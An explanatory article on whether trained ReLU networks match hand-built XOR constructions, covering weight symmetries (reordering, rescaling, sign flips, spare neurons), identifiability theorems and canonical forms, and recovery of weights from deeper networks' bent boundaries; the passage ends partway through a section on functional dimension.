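# Do trained ReLU networks match hand-built constructions? Symmetries, non-unique solutions and what weights reveal

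## A task that several sets of weights solve

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training usually sets these numbers, changing them gradually until the outputs fit a collection of examples. For a small enough task, a person can also choose the numbers by hand and check that every answer is right. The two methods seldom produce the same numbers, even when both networks make no mistakes.

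Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network does what it does, often by inferring a mechanism from the numbers inside it. If very different numbers can do the same job, researchers have to know which differences reflect a different mechanism and which do not. This problem appears even in a task as simple as XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two bits as input and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

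### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, sums the products, adds another number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, σ(x) = max(0, x), which returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

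Neurons sit in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), explain the name: the training examples show what the final output should be, but contain nothing about what the neurons in between should produce. One hidden layer is enough for XOR. (Some authors count the output as a layer too, and call the same network "two-layer".)

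Training reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error such as the average squared difference between its outputs and the correct ones. Gradient descent starts from random parameters, computes which way to change each one to lower the loss, moves them all a small step that way, and repeats. A seed is the number that fixes the random start, so a run with another seed starts from different parameters and may well end with different ones. Many runs add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes each weight towards zero unless it is needed to fit the examples. Accuracy is the share of inputs that get the right label. It is a coarser measure than the loss because, with a cut-off at 0.5, outputs of 0.7 and 1 both count as a 1.

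Researchers write weights by hand partly to prove that a network of a given size can do a task. Such a construction, meaning a set of parameters that someone has written down without training, doesn't prove that training will find a solution. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, training can fail on a function that the network could represent because the optimizer may never find the right parameters, or may choose a wrong function that happens to fit the examples. *investigating basin volume with xor networks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with sigmoid neurons, which use a smooth S-shaped curve in place of ReLU. The networks were big enough to represent XOR, but most of 100 training runs got stuck at three right answers out of four.

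The other reason to write weights by hand is to test interpretability methods on a network whose mechanism is already known. Whoever wrote the weights can check whether a method recovers that mechanism, whereas a trained network comes without a known mechanism to check against.

### Two constructions for XOR

A network without a hidden layer cannot solve XOR. It computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so f(0,0) + f(1,1) always equals f(0,1) + f(1,0). XOR needs f(0,0) and f(1,1) to be below 0.5 and f(0,1) and f(1,0) to be above it, so the first sum would have to be less than 1 and the second more than 1. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the linear model with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 everywhere.

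Two hidden ReLU neurons remove the obstacle. The textbook gives this construction:

A = σ(x₁ + x₂) − 2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

*Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives another, and describes it as one solution out of infinitely many:

B = σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁)

The table works both out on the four XOR inputs, and on one further point that is not part of the task.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | σ(x₁+x₂) | σ(x₁+x₂−1) | A | σ(x₁−x₂) | σ(x₂−x₁) | B |
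|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B both solve the task perfectly, but they compute different functions. A depends only on the sum of the inputs. Its output rises to 1 as the sum grows from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum reaches 2, which makes a ridge along the diagonal from (0,1) to (1,0). B is the distance between the two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|, and has a valley along the opposite diagonal. The two functions agree on all four edges of the square and differ only in the interior, with the largest difference at the center.

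Neither is wrong there, because XOR is defined only for inputs of 0 and 1, and in the textbook's setup the only aim is to fit the four combinations of those inputs.

### How much room a perfect score leaves

The general network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is

f = v₁σ(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + b₂) + c

which has nine parameters: four incoming weights, two hidden biases, two outgoing weights and an output bias. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) makes the same count, and alludes to the old joke that with enough free parameters one can fit an elephant. With a cut-off at 0.5, perfect accuracy imposes just four conditions on the nine numbers:

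- f(0,0) < 0.5
- f(0,1) > 0.5
- f(1,0) > 0.5
- f(1,1) < 0.5

These are inequalities, and A satisfies each of them with room to spare. If each of A's nine numbers changes by up to 0.02, in whichever direction does the most harm, the output at (0,0) rises to 0.04 at most, and the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0) drop no lower than 0.84. The tightest case is (1,1), where the output can reach 0.26, still well short of 0.5. (For changes of up to ε, the worst output at (1,1) is 13ε, so accuracy stays perfect until ε is a little over 0.038.) So every network in a small nine-dimensional box around A has perfect accuracy, the box holds infinitely many networks, and there is another such box around B.

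Perhaps the culprit is the generous cut-off? Demanding outputs of exactly 0, 1, 1 and 0 turns the four inequalities into four equations, but four equations in nine unknowns still leave, as a rule, five directions in which to move. One can write down a whole family of exact solutions by shifting the point at which A's second neuron switches on:

σ(x₁ + x₂) − (2/(2 − t)) · σ(x₁ + x₂ − t), for any t from 1 up to but not including 2

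Setting t = 1 gives A. Setting t = 1.5 gives C = σ(x₁ + x₂) − 4σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), which is exactly right on all four inputs but outputs 1.5 at (0.75, 0.75), where A outputs 0.5. Zero loss on the four inputs therefore does not distinguish A from C.

### Where training ends up on XOR

After presenting construction A, Goodfellow and colleagues write that gradient descent could reach A or other equivalent solutions, depending on the starting values, but that in practice it "would usually not find clean, easily understood, integer-valued solutions". *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019), an early test, reports on trained networks with two hidden ReLU neurons and a ReLU at the output. Training produced two different sets of weights, both of which approximated XOR at the corners. Most of the networks that converged learned the same function, and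 another function was the next most common.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller count in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, each from a different random start, using a popular variant of gradient descent. Of these, 296 reached a very strict loss target. They grouped the 296 by similarity, ignoring differences in the order and scale of the neurons, and found six types of solution, with 88, 83, 34, 34, 32 and 25 networks.

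Theiss and colleagues code the bits as −1 and +1. Converting these back to 0 and 1 shows that both hand constructions are among the six types. The type with 83 networks is B and one of the types with 34 is A, up to a stretch and a shift of the output. The other four types differ from A and B only outside the square. Inside it, two of them coincide with A and two with B. In total, 156 networks have A's ridge and 140 have B's valley. If each network behaves like the typical member of its group, a little over half of these networks would label (0.5, 0.5) as 1 and the rest would label it 0, purely because of their random seeds.

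The textbook's pessimism was justified for the raw weights. The trained networks had much larger outgoing weights than the tidy versions, and nobody would have recognized A or B from them. But the neurons' boundaries, the lines in the input plane where they switch on, were regular. Of the 592 hidden neurons, 573 had their boundary at one of two standard distances from the origin, and all but two had it at one of four standard angles. Two-neuron networks have little room for irregularity, though, and the runs lasted ten million steps, so larger networks or shorter runs may be less regular. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that other training settings would produce only these six types.

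Coetzee and Stonick's *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem* (1996) uses "solution" to mean a point where the loss is locally flat, so a solution need not be a network that gets XOR right. Among these points, saddle points, from which some direction still leads downhill, vastly outnumber local minima.

### Four degrees of sameness

Whether a trained network matches a construction depends on what counts as a match. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys ways to change a network's parameters without changing the result. It distinguishes them by what has to stay fixed (the function, or only the loss) and over which inputs (all of them, or only some). Similar distinctions give four degrees of sameness, from strict to loose.

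1. Same weights up to reordering and rescaling. Swapping the two hidden neurons, along with their weights, changes nothing but the order of a sum. Rescaling works because σ(kz) = kσ(z) for any positive k: multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by k, divide its outgoing weight by k, and the output stays as it was.
2. Same function on all inputs. This is weaker, because there are other ways to leave a function alone. The simplest needs a spare neuron. If a third hidden neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights can be anything at all.
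3. Same outputs on the data. A, B and C are the same in this sense, and in neither of the stricter ones.
4. Same predicted labels. Multiply A's outgoing weights by 0.8 and the outputs become 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The outputs differ from A's, and every label is still right. Accuracy can establish only this much.

Two networks that are the same in one sense are also the same in every looser sense. The examples show that, at each step, networks can be the same in the looser sense without being the same in the stricter one.

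Even the strictest degree covers networks that look nothing alike on paper. Weight decay provides an example. Theiss and colleagues show that, for a fixed function, the sum of squared parameters can be smallest only when each neuron's incoming parameters, taken as a vector, have the same length as its outgoing ones. Construction A does not meet that condition. Among all its rescaled copies, the one with the smallest sum of squares is, to two decimals,

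1.19 · σ(0.84x₁ + 0.84x₂) − 1.86 · σ(1.07x₁ + 1.07x₂ − 1.07)

which is A again, with the whole numbers gone. The saving is slight, a sum of 9.76 against 10, but a penalty on squared weights favors the ugly version all the same. A reader who met these numbers in a trained network might easily miss that they are the textbook's solution.

The scale doesn't show whether two networks run the same algorithm. A and B give the same outputs on the data but compute them differently. A's hidden layer produces identical values for (0,1) and (1,0), the two inputs whose answer is 1, while B's does so for (0,0) and (1,1), the two whose answer is 0. This looks like good evidence for two algorithms, but Theiss and colleagues give a reason for caution about comparing hidden layers in general. They measured how similar a network's hidden-layer responses are from one input to another, then compared the resulting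 patterns across networks. As expected, the patterns of ridge networks and valley networks were nearly uncorrelated. But with spare neurons added, two networks that compute exactly the same function could also have nearly uncorrelated patterns, and networks that compute different functions could have highly correlated ones.

A single network can also fit more than one account of its algorithm, as researchers found when they enumerated explanations of one trained XOR network. The LessWrong post raises the question of what it means for two networks to "implement the same algorithm", and one of its examples shows why this is hard to define. In a network with a spare neuron, two hidden neurons computed the same logic function and each supplied half of the weight to the output. Deleting one of them broke the network, and doubling the outgoing weight of the other repaired it. Most people would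 probably say that the original and repaired networks use the same algorithm, although one has a neuron that the other lacks.

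## Proofs for one hidden layer: which weight changes keep the function

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, mathematicians have worked out every weight change that preserves the function. Reordering or rescaling the neurons preserves it in any network. The other changes preserve it only when the weights have special values. Random weights almost never have these values, but the weights of small hand-built networks often do.

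Write the network as

f(x) = Mσ(Wx + b) + c

where x is the list of inputs. Each row of the matrix W holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, b holds the hidden biases, each column of M holds one neuron's outgoing weights, and c is the output bias. The ReLU σ acts on each neuron separately. With n neurons and a single output, the formula becomes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c

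in which w₁·x means neuron 1's weights times the inputs, added up.

### Reordering and rescaling

Let P be a matrix that shuffles the entries of a list. Since σ treats all entries alike, shuffling before it or after it gives the same result: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). To reorder the neurons, replace W with PW, b with Pb and M with MP⁻¹. The output is then

MP⁻¹σ(PWx + Pb) + c = MP⁻¹Pσ(Wx + b) + c = Mσ(Wx + b) + c

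Construction A for XOR, σ(x₁ + x₂) − 2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), has M = (1, −2), b = (0, −1) and both rows of W equal to (1, 1). Swapping its neurons gives M = (−2, 1) and b = (−1, 0). A program that compared the parameters entry by entry would find four mismatches.

The same algebra works for rescaling, with a diagonal matrix of positive numbers in place of P, because σ(kz) = kσ(z) for every positive k. With k = 4, the term −2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) in construction A becomes −0.5σ(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4). At the input (1, 1), the neuron now returns 4 instead of 1, but it still contributes −2 to the output. The rule fails for negative k. For example, if k = −1 and z = 3, then σ(kz) is 0 but kσ(z) is −3.

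A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, or 2 for two neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. Each neuron also has a scale that can be set freely, so the equivalent parameters form a continuous n-dimensional surface for each ordering. Requiring exact answers on XOR usually leaves five directions free in parameter space. Two of these are rescalings, which don't change the function, and the other three change it somewhere away from the four inputs.

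### Why a rotation breaks the network

Without the ReLU, far more weight changes would keep the function. Zhao and colleagues explain that when the hidden layer is linear, one can multiply it by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the outgoing weights. These matrices include rotations, which mix the neurons together, so individual neurons in a linear network mean very little because mixtures of them would work equally well.

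Suppose we rotate a hidden layer of two ReLU neurons by 45 degrees. If the totals entering the ReLU were (0, 1), they become (−0.71, 0.71), and the ReLU turns them into (0, 0.71). If they were (0.5, 0.5), they become (0, 0.71), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The rotated layer therefore gives the same values in two cases where the original layer gave different ones, and no choice of outgoing weights can recover the difference.

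To rule out every other kind of mixing, suppose a matrix G mixes the totals before the ReLU and a matrix R compensates afterwards, so that σ(Gz) = Rσ(z) for every z.

- Set one neuron's total to −1 and the rest to 0. The right side is zero, so G's column for that neuron has no positive entry after a change of sign, which means it has no negative entries.
- Set the same total to +1. Now R must have the same column as G.
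- Keep that total at 1 and set another neuron's total to −t. The right side stays the same however large t is. So wherever the column of the positive neuron has a positive entry, the column of the other neuron must have a zero.

G must also be invertible, so each of its rows has exactly one positive entry and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix can only reorder and rescale the neurons. In a linear network, G could be any invertible matrix, including one that mixes neurons together.

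### Spare neurons

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use "hidden symmetries" to mean weight changes that keep the function, other than reordering and rescaling neurons. The easiest ones to find involve neurons the network doesn't need.

In a network with two inputs, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its two incoming weights and its bias can take any values without changing the function. A neuron with bias b, outgoing weight v and incoming weights that are all zero returns the constant σ(b), so deleting it and adding vσ(b) to the output bias also leaves the function unchanged. If b is zero or negative as well, the neuron is dead in the strictest sense, since it outputs zero for every possible input.

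Practitioners often call a neuron dead when it stays off on all their data, which is a weaker condition than being off on every input. Adding the term 5σ(x₁ + x₂ − 3) to construction A creates a neuron that is off on the entire XOR square, so no test with inputs between 0 and 1 could detect it. But at (2, 2) it raises the output from −2 to 3. Deleting such a neuron preserves the outputs on the data but changes the function.

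Duplicates bring a different kind of freedom. If one neuron's incoming weights and bias are λ times another's, for a positive λ, then

v₁σ(z) + v₂σ(λz) = (v₁ + λv₂)σ(z)

and only the sum v₁ + λv₂ matters. One could split the −2 in construction A between two identical neurons as −1 and −1, as −5 and 3, or as 100 and −102. With the last split, anyone who looked at one of the neurons alone would badly overestimate its importance. Outgoing weights of 100 and −100 cancel completely. Theiss and colleagues call such a set of neurons a zero group, and its members can respond strongly to the input while contributing nothing to the output.

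### Flipping signs

Two neurons can share a boundary and still not be duplicates, if they switch on at opposite sides of it. Construction B for XOR, σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁), is a pair of this sort. Its neurons cannot merge into one, but ReLUs that face opposite ways obey an identity of their own:

σ(z) − σ(−z) = z

Two ReLUs can add up to a straight line, because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. For z = 3 the left side is 3 − 0, and for z = −3 it is 0 − 3. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (2020), use three such pairs to build a network that returns zero everywhere: σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂). All its weights are 0, 1 or −1, none of its six neurons is dead, and no two are duplicates.

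Rearranged, the identity gives σ(z) = σ(−z) + z. So if one flips the sign of a neuron's incoming weights and bias, the output loses a linear term, v(w·x + b). Flipping a single working neuron always changes the function. Flipping several at once can leave it intact, provided that their linear terms cancel. The condition is that, over the flipped neurons,

the sum of vᵢwᵢ is zero

The part that depends on x then vanishes, leaving a constant, the sum of vᵢbᵢ, which we add to the output bias.

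Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with three neurons:

θ₁: σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6

θ₂: σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10

Every incoming weight and hidden bias in θ₂ has the opposite sign from its counterpart in θ₁. The outgoing weights are all 1 in both networks, and the output bias changes from −6 to −10. The incoming weight vectors of θ₁ are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which sum to (0, 0), so the condition holds. The hidden biases of θ₁ sum to −2 − 1 − 1 = −4, which is the required change in the output bias. The table shows the calculation for four inputs.

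| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden neurons of θ₁ | Output of θ₁ | Hidden neurons of θ₂ | Output of θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | −6 | 2, 1, 1 | −6 |
| (3, 3) | 4, 0, 0 | −2 | 0, 4, 4 | −2 |
| (−3, 0) | 0, 2, 0 | −4 | 5, 0, 1 | −4 |
| (−2, 5) | 1, 1, 0 | −4 | 0, 0, 6 | −4 |

Subtracting one formula from the other gives (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) − 6 + 10 = 0, so the two formulas are equal for all inputs.

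This is a problem for reading a mechanism off the weights. Someone who studied θ₁ would probably describe three detectors, each inactive until the input crosses a threshold. In θ₂, all three neurons are active in the central triangle and their slopes cancel, while the neurons of θ₁ are inactive there. Away from the boundaries, a neuron of θ₁ is on exactly when its counterpart in θ₂ is off. Both descriptions are accurate for their own networks, and knowing the function's value on every input would not favor one over the other.

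The function does settle where the boundaries are and how sharply it bends at each. One can see this by splitting the ReLU into σ(z) = ½|z| + ½z, as Theiss and colleagues do. A flip leaves |z| alone and affects only the linear half. Written this way, θ₁ and θ₂ both become

½|x₁ + x₂ − 2| + ½|x₁ + 1| + ½|x₂ + 1| − 8

Theiss and colleagues use the split as an exact test. Reordering, rescaling, flips and the handling of spare neurons can turn one set of parameters into another if and only if both have the same total bend at each boundary and the same leftover linear function.

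Ramakrishnan's pair also refutes a lemma by Grigsby and colleagues. The lemma states that a network has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling if it meets certain geometric conditions. Ramakrishnan observes that θ₁ meets those conditions, yet θ₂ is neither a reordered nor a rescaled copy of it. Ramakrishnan conjectures but does not prove that the conditions still rule out unexpected equivalents close to a given set of parameters. Petzka and colleagues had already published a pair of the same kind in 2020. With all biases zero, their two networks are σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) and the same expression with every sign inside the ReLUs reversed.

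### How easily hand-built weights meet the condition

For random weights, the sum is exactly zero with probability zero. Extra outputs make cancellation harder, because the same flipped neurons have to cancel for each output separately. If θ₁ had a second output that depended only on the neuron σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2), the flip would change the function.

Cancellation is common, however, when the weights are small whole numbers. One example is a network with two inputs and one output, where every incoming and outgoing weight is 1 or −1 and the biases differ in size so that no two neurons share a boundary. Each product vᵢwᵢ is then one of four vectors, (±1, ±1), and a group of neurons can cancel only if it contains two opposite vectors. Some group cancels in a quarter of all cases with two neurons, in 36 of 64 cases (56%) with three, and in 77% with four. If one of a neuron's two incoming weights may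 also be 0, as in θ₁, the share for three neurons is 192 of 512 cases, or 37.5%. Every network in which a group cancels has a sign-flipped twin that is not a reordered or rescaled copy.

The share of cases that meet the condition falls quickly as inputs are added. For three neurons with ten inputs and weights of ±1, it is only about 0.3%. So the problem mostly concerns tiny networks with simple weights such as ±1, which are the kind people write down as examples.

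For constructions A and B, flipping neurons gives no new solutions beyond reordering and rescaling. In A, the products are (1, 1) and (−2, −2), and no group of them sums to zero. In B, they are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which do sum to zero, but flipping both neurons just turns each into the other. So any network with two hidden neurons that computes exactly the same function as A or B is a reordered and rescaled copy of that construction.

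Petzka and colleagues warn that special cases can have effects even when they hold only approximately. If we change one incoming weight in θ₁ from 1 to 1.01, as in σ(1.01x₁ + x₂ − 2), and flip everything as before, the two functions differ by 0.01x₁, which is at most 0.05 for inputs between −5 and 5. Few measurements on a trained network would detect that difference, although the two sets of weights are far apart. Such near cancellations are more likely in wider networks. Twenty neurons form over a million different groups, and with only two inputs, some group probably comes close to canceling.

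### What the theorems establish

Petzka and colleagues proved that no other weight changes keep the function in a network with one hidden layer and one output. Once dead neurons are removed and duplicates merged, two networks that compute the same function differ only in the order and scaling of their neurons, provided that no two neurons in the same network share a boundary and no group of neurons meets the flip condition. If a group does meet the flip condition, the networks can also differ by flips, but in no other way. For neurons that share a boundary, one also has to add up their linear parts and treat the total as a separate linear neuron.

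The proof uses the fact that each ReLU neuron bends the function along its boundary, and neurons with other boundaries cannot cancel that bend. Two networks with the same function must therefore have the same boundaries, so their neurons pair up one to one. The size of the bend fixes each neuron's combined strength (the outgoing weight times the length of the incoming vector). Paired neurons can then differ only in how that strength is divided between incoming and outgoing weights (rescaling) and in which side of the boundary they are active on (flipping).

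According to Ramakrishnan's abstract, earlier complete classifications left out ReLU. That seems to slightly overstate the paper's novelty, given the 2020 result, but the paper does extend the classification to any number of outputs and to networks that still contain spare neurons. Ramakrishnan combines two networks into one larger network that computes their difference, so the two compute the same function exactly when the larger network returns zero everywhere. Ramakrishnan shows that, after spare neurons are removed and duplicates merged, this happens only if no neurons remain or the remaining neurons form opposite pairs whose linear parts cancel, as in the six-neuron network above.

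Ramakrishnan also proves a density theorem, which states that arbitrarily close to any set of parameters there is another whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling. The proof gives a stronger result, that all the exceptions satisfy at least one equation from a finite list, such as "this outgoing weight is zero", "these two neurons have proportional incoming weights and biases" or "these products sum to zero". Parameters drawn at random from any continuous distribution, such as the usual starting weights, have probability zero of satisfying any of these equations. The parameters of a network with one hidden layer are therefore called generically identifiable, meaning that the function determines them up to order and scale.

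Trained networks can have special weights, because training does not draw weights at random. In construction B, the two neurons share a single boundary. Random weights have zero probability of producing this, but gradient descent arrived at B's type, to within numerical precision, in more than a quarter of the successful XOR runs of Theiss and colleagues. Weight decay can also lead to special weights, because it pushes unneeded weights towards zero, where the spare-neuron symmetries arise. Deeper networks are more complicated still, since a second hidden layer receives only inputs that are zero or positive.

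### Networks that use tanh

Mathematicians settled the same question much earlier for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged. Rescaling does not work, because tanh(2z) has a different shape from tanh(z) that no outgoing weight can correct. As Petzka and colleagues recount, Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no removable neurons, reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only ways to keep the function.

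A tanh layer of n neurons therefore has n! × 2ⁿ equivalent versions, about 3.7 billion for ten neurons. These versions are isolated points, whereas those of a ReLU layer form continuous sheets. The function of a typical tanh network determines the size of each weight but not the signs of each neuron, whereas a typical ReLU network's function determines the signs but not the scale.

Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, extended the uniqueness result to generic tanh networks of any depth. They assume that every bias is nonzero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that the ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron is never a fraction whose denominator is below a certain bound. Almost all random weights satisfy these conditions, but small whole numbers may not. A tanh network with construction A's numbers would violate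 them, because it has a bias of zero and incoming weights in the ratio 1 to 1. Its weights might still be unique, but this theorem could not prove it.

### A canonical form

Checking whether a trained network matches a construction requires removing weight differences that do not change the function. This can be done with a canonical form, which is a standard version of a network. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, requires a canonical form to be the same for all equivalent networks, unique or nearly so, and produced by a definite algorithm. For one hidden layer, a suitable procedure has four steps.

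1. Remove spare neurons. Delete every neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Delete every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, and add its constant contribution to the output bias.
2. Merge duplicates. Where two neurons have proportional incoming weights and biases, with a positive factor, keep one and give it the combined outgoing weight. If that comes to zero, delete it as well.
3. Fix the scale. With one output, rescale each neuron until its outgoing weight is 1 or −1, as Ramakrishnan does. With several outputs this is generally impossible, and one can instead scale each neuron's incoming parameters to length 1, as Kutomanov does, and pass the factor on to the outgoing weights.
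4. Sort the neurons by a fixed rule. Ramakrishnan puts those with a positive outgoing weight before the negative ones and then orders each set by its incoming weights, largest first.

Consider this network with five hidden neurons:

−0.5σ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 0·σ(7x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) + 0.25σ(4x₁ + 4x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 3σ(2) − 6

The neuron with the outgoing weight 0 goes. So does the constant neuron, whose contribution of 6 cancels the output bias. The terms −0.5σ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) and −σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) merge into −2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1). After fixing the scale and sorting, what remains is

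σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

which is also the canonical form of construction A. The rescaled copy of A that weight decay favors, with its 1.19s and 0.84s, reduces to the same formula apart from rounding.

Sorting neurons is unstable on real trained weights. If two neurons have first weights of 1.00 and 1.01, a tiny change can reverse their order, and comparing the networks position by position then gives a large difference. Kutomanov considers this instability the key drawback of existing orderings and proposes matching the neurons of two networks by the sets of inputs on which they switch on. This avoids sorting but does not account for sign flips. In Ramakrishnan's pair, no neuron of θ₁ switches on for the same set of inputs as any neuron of θ₂, so the method would give a nonzero distance between two networks that compute the same function.

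The four steps do not remove sign flips either. They change only the order of the neurons in θ₁ and θ₂, so the results still differ. Replacing steps 3 and 4 with the absolute-value form catches these cases. That form lists each boundary once with its total bend, along with the leftover linear function. For networks with one hidden layer, two such lists agree exactly when the networks compute the same function.

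## Proofs for deeper networks: when the function fixes the weights

With one hidden layer, the function determines almost every set of weights up to the order and scale of the neurons. With more hidden layers, this holds for only some networks. Others share their function with a continuous family of weights that differ by more than order and scale, and random weights can produce either kind of network.

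### Boundaries that bend

The boundary of a first-layer neuron is a straight line in the input plane (or a hyperplane, with more than two inputs). These lines cut the plane into regions where each first-layer neuron stays either on or off, so the layer computes a single linear formula in each region.

Neurons in the second layer receive their inputs through the first, and this bends their boundaries. Take a second-layer neuron σ(z) with

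z = 2σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − 2

The two first-layer neurons, σ(x₁) and σ(x₂), have their boundaries along the axes. The boundary of the second-layer neuron is the set of points where z = 0, and its equation depends on the quadrant:

| Quadrant | z | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | x₂ − 2 | horizontal line x₂ = 2 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 | sloping line from (0, 2) to (1, 0) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | 2x₁ − 2 | vertical line x₁ = 1 |
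| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | −2 | none |

The pieces join into one line that bends at (0, 2) and (1, 0), where it crosses the boundaries of the first-layer neurons.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that this pattern is general. Except for special weights, and provided all the boundaries are visible in the output, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. So when two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer, and if neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. A map of the boundaries is therefore enough to work out how many layers the network has and which neurons are in each.

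### Recovering weights from the bends

The bends also give the weights. In the example, follow the boundary from left to right across the line x₁ = 0. On the left it is horizontal, so z grows fastest in the direction (0, 1). On the right it slopes, and z grows fastest in the direction (2, 1). The only thing that changed at the crossing is that σ(x₁) switched on, which adds its weight w times (1, 0). Since the map shows directions but not lengths, the equation needs an unknown factor c:

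c · (2, 1) = (0, 1) + w · (1, 0)

The second coordinate gives c = 1, and the first then gives w = 2, which is correct. The same calculation at the other bend gives a weight of 1 for σ(x₂). The bias must be −2, because z is zero at (0, 2). The choice of length 1 for the first direction was arbitrary because the neuron can be rescaled.

The line x₁ = 0 alone does not determine on which side its neuron is active. If the neuron were σ(−x₁), another neuron would have to supply the term 2x₁, since 2σ(x₁) = 2σ(−x₁) + 2x₁. The only other neuron depends on x₂ and cannot supply it, so the first neuron must be active where x₁ > 0.

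Rolnick and Körding turned this into an algorithm that needs only the ability to query the network:

1. Query the network along long random lines and narrow down the points where the slope of the output changes. Each such point lies on some neuron's boundary.
2. Find more boundary points close to each one and fit a hyperplane through them.
3. Check distant points on that hyperplane. If the slope changes there too, the boundary never bends, so the neuron is in the first layer. The equation of the hyperplane gives its weights and bias, up to scale and sign.
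4. From each leftover point, follow the boundary until it crosses one that is already known. Fit a new hyperplane on the far side and compute the weight from the bend. Repeat until the boundary has crossed those of all neurons in the preceding layer.
5. Solve for the signs in the preceding layer, then move on to the next layer.

They tested the algorithm on untrained networks and on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits or to memorize arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four hidden layers to very high accuracy. It did the same for the second layer of networks with two hidden layers, though it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. The networks were small, with most layers only ten neurons wide, but the results show that weights can still be recovered from a network's function after training.

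### What the method assumes

The method requires every region to have its own linear formula. This fails if all the neurons of a later layer are off across several regions, because the output is then constant there and the boundaries between the regions disappear. The boundaries of any two connected neurons must also cross somewhere, because otherwise there is no bend to measure. Finally, the outputs must be accurate, since according to Rolnick and Körding, adding noise to them is enough to make the method fail.

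Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out that the recovery proof shows only that two networks with the same function must match if both meet its conditions. It does not rule out a third network that violates the conditions and still computes the same function. The signs in the last hidden layer can also be ambiguous, because no later hidden layer has boundaries that bend there. Ramakrishnan's sign-flipped pair is an example, although this ambiguity arises only for special weights.

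When a network has special weights, its function may not determine which layer a boundary comes from. Grillo and Montúfar give the function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)), whose boundaries are three rays that meet at (1, 0). They give three networks that compute it, all with multiples of ½ as weights. In each network, a different ray comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second.

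### Functional dimension

A looser question is how many independent ways the function can change when the parameters change slightly. For a given set of inputs, one can compute how fast each output changes with each parameter and put the results in a matrix with a row for each output value and a column for each parameter. The rank of this matrix is the largest number of columns none of which is a linear combination of the others. The functional dimension at those parameters is the highest rank over all choices of inputs, and the functional dimension of an architecture is the highest value over all parameter settings.

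A network with a single hidden neuron, f = vσ(wx + b) + c, shows why this is less than the number of parameters. Where the neuron is on, the rates of change are:

- for v: wx + b
- for w: vx
- for b: v
- for c: 1

Where the ReLU is off, the first three derivatives are zero and the last is still 1. So w times the second column plus b times the third always equals v times the first. The four parameters give a rank of only 3, because the rescaling direction is lost.

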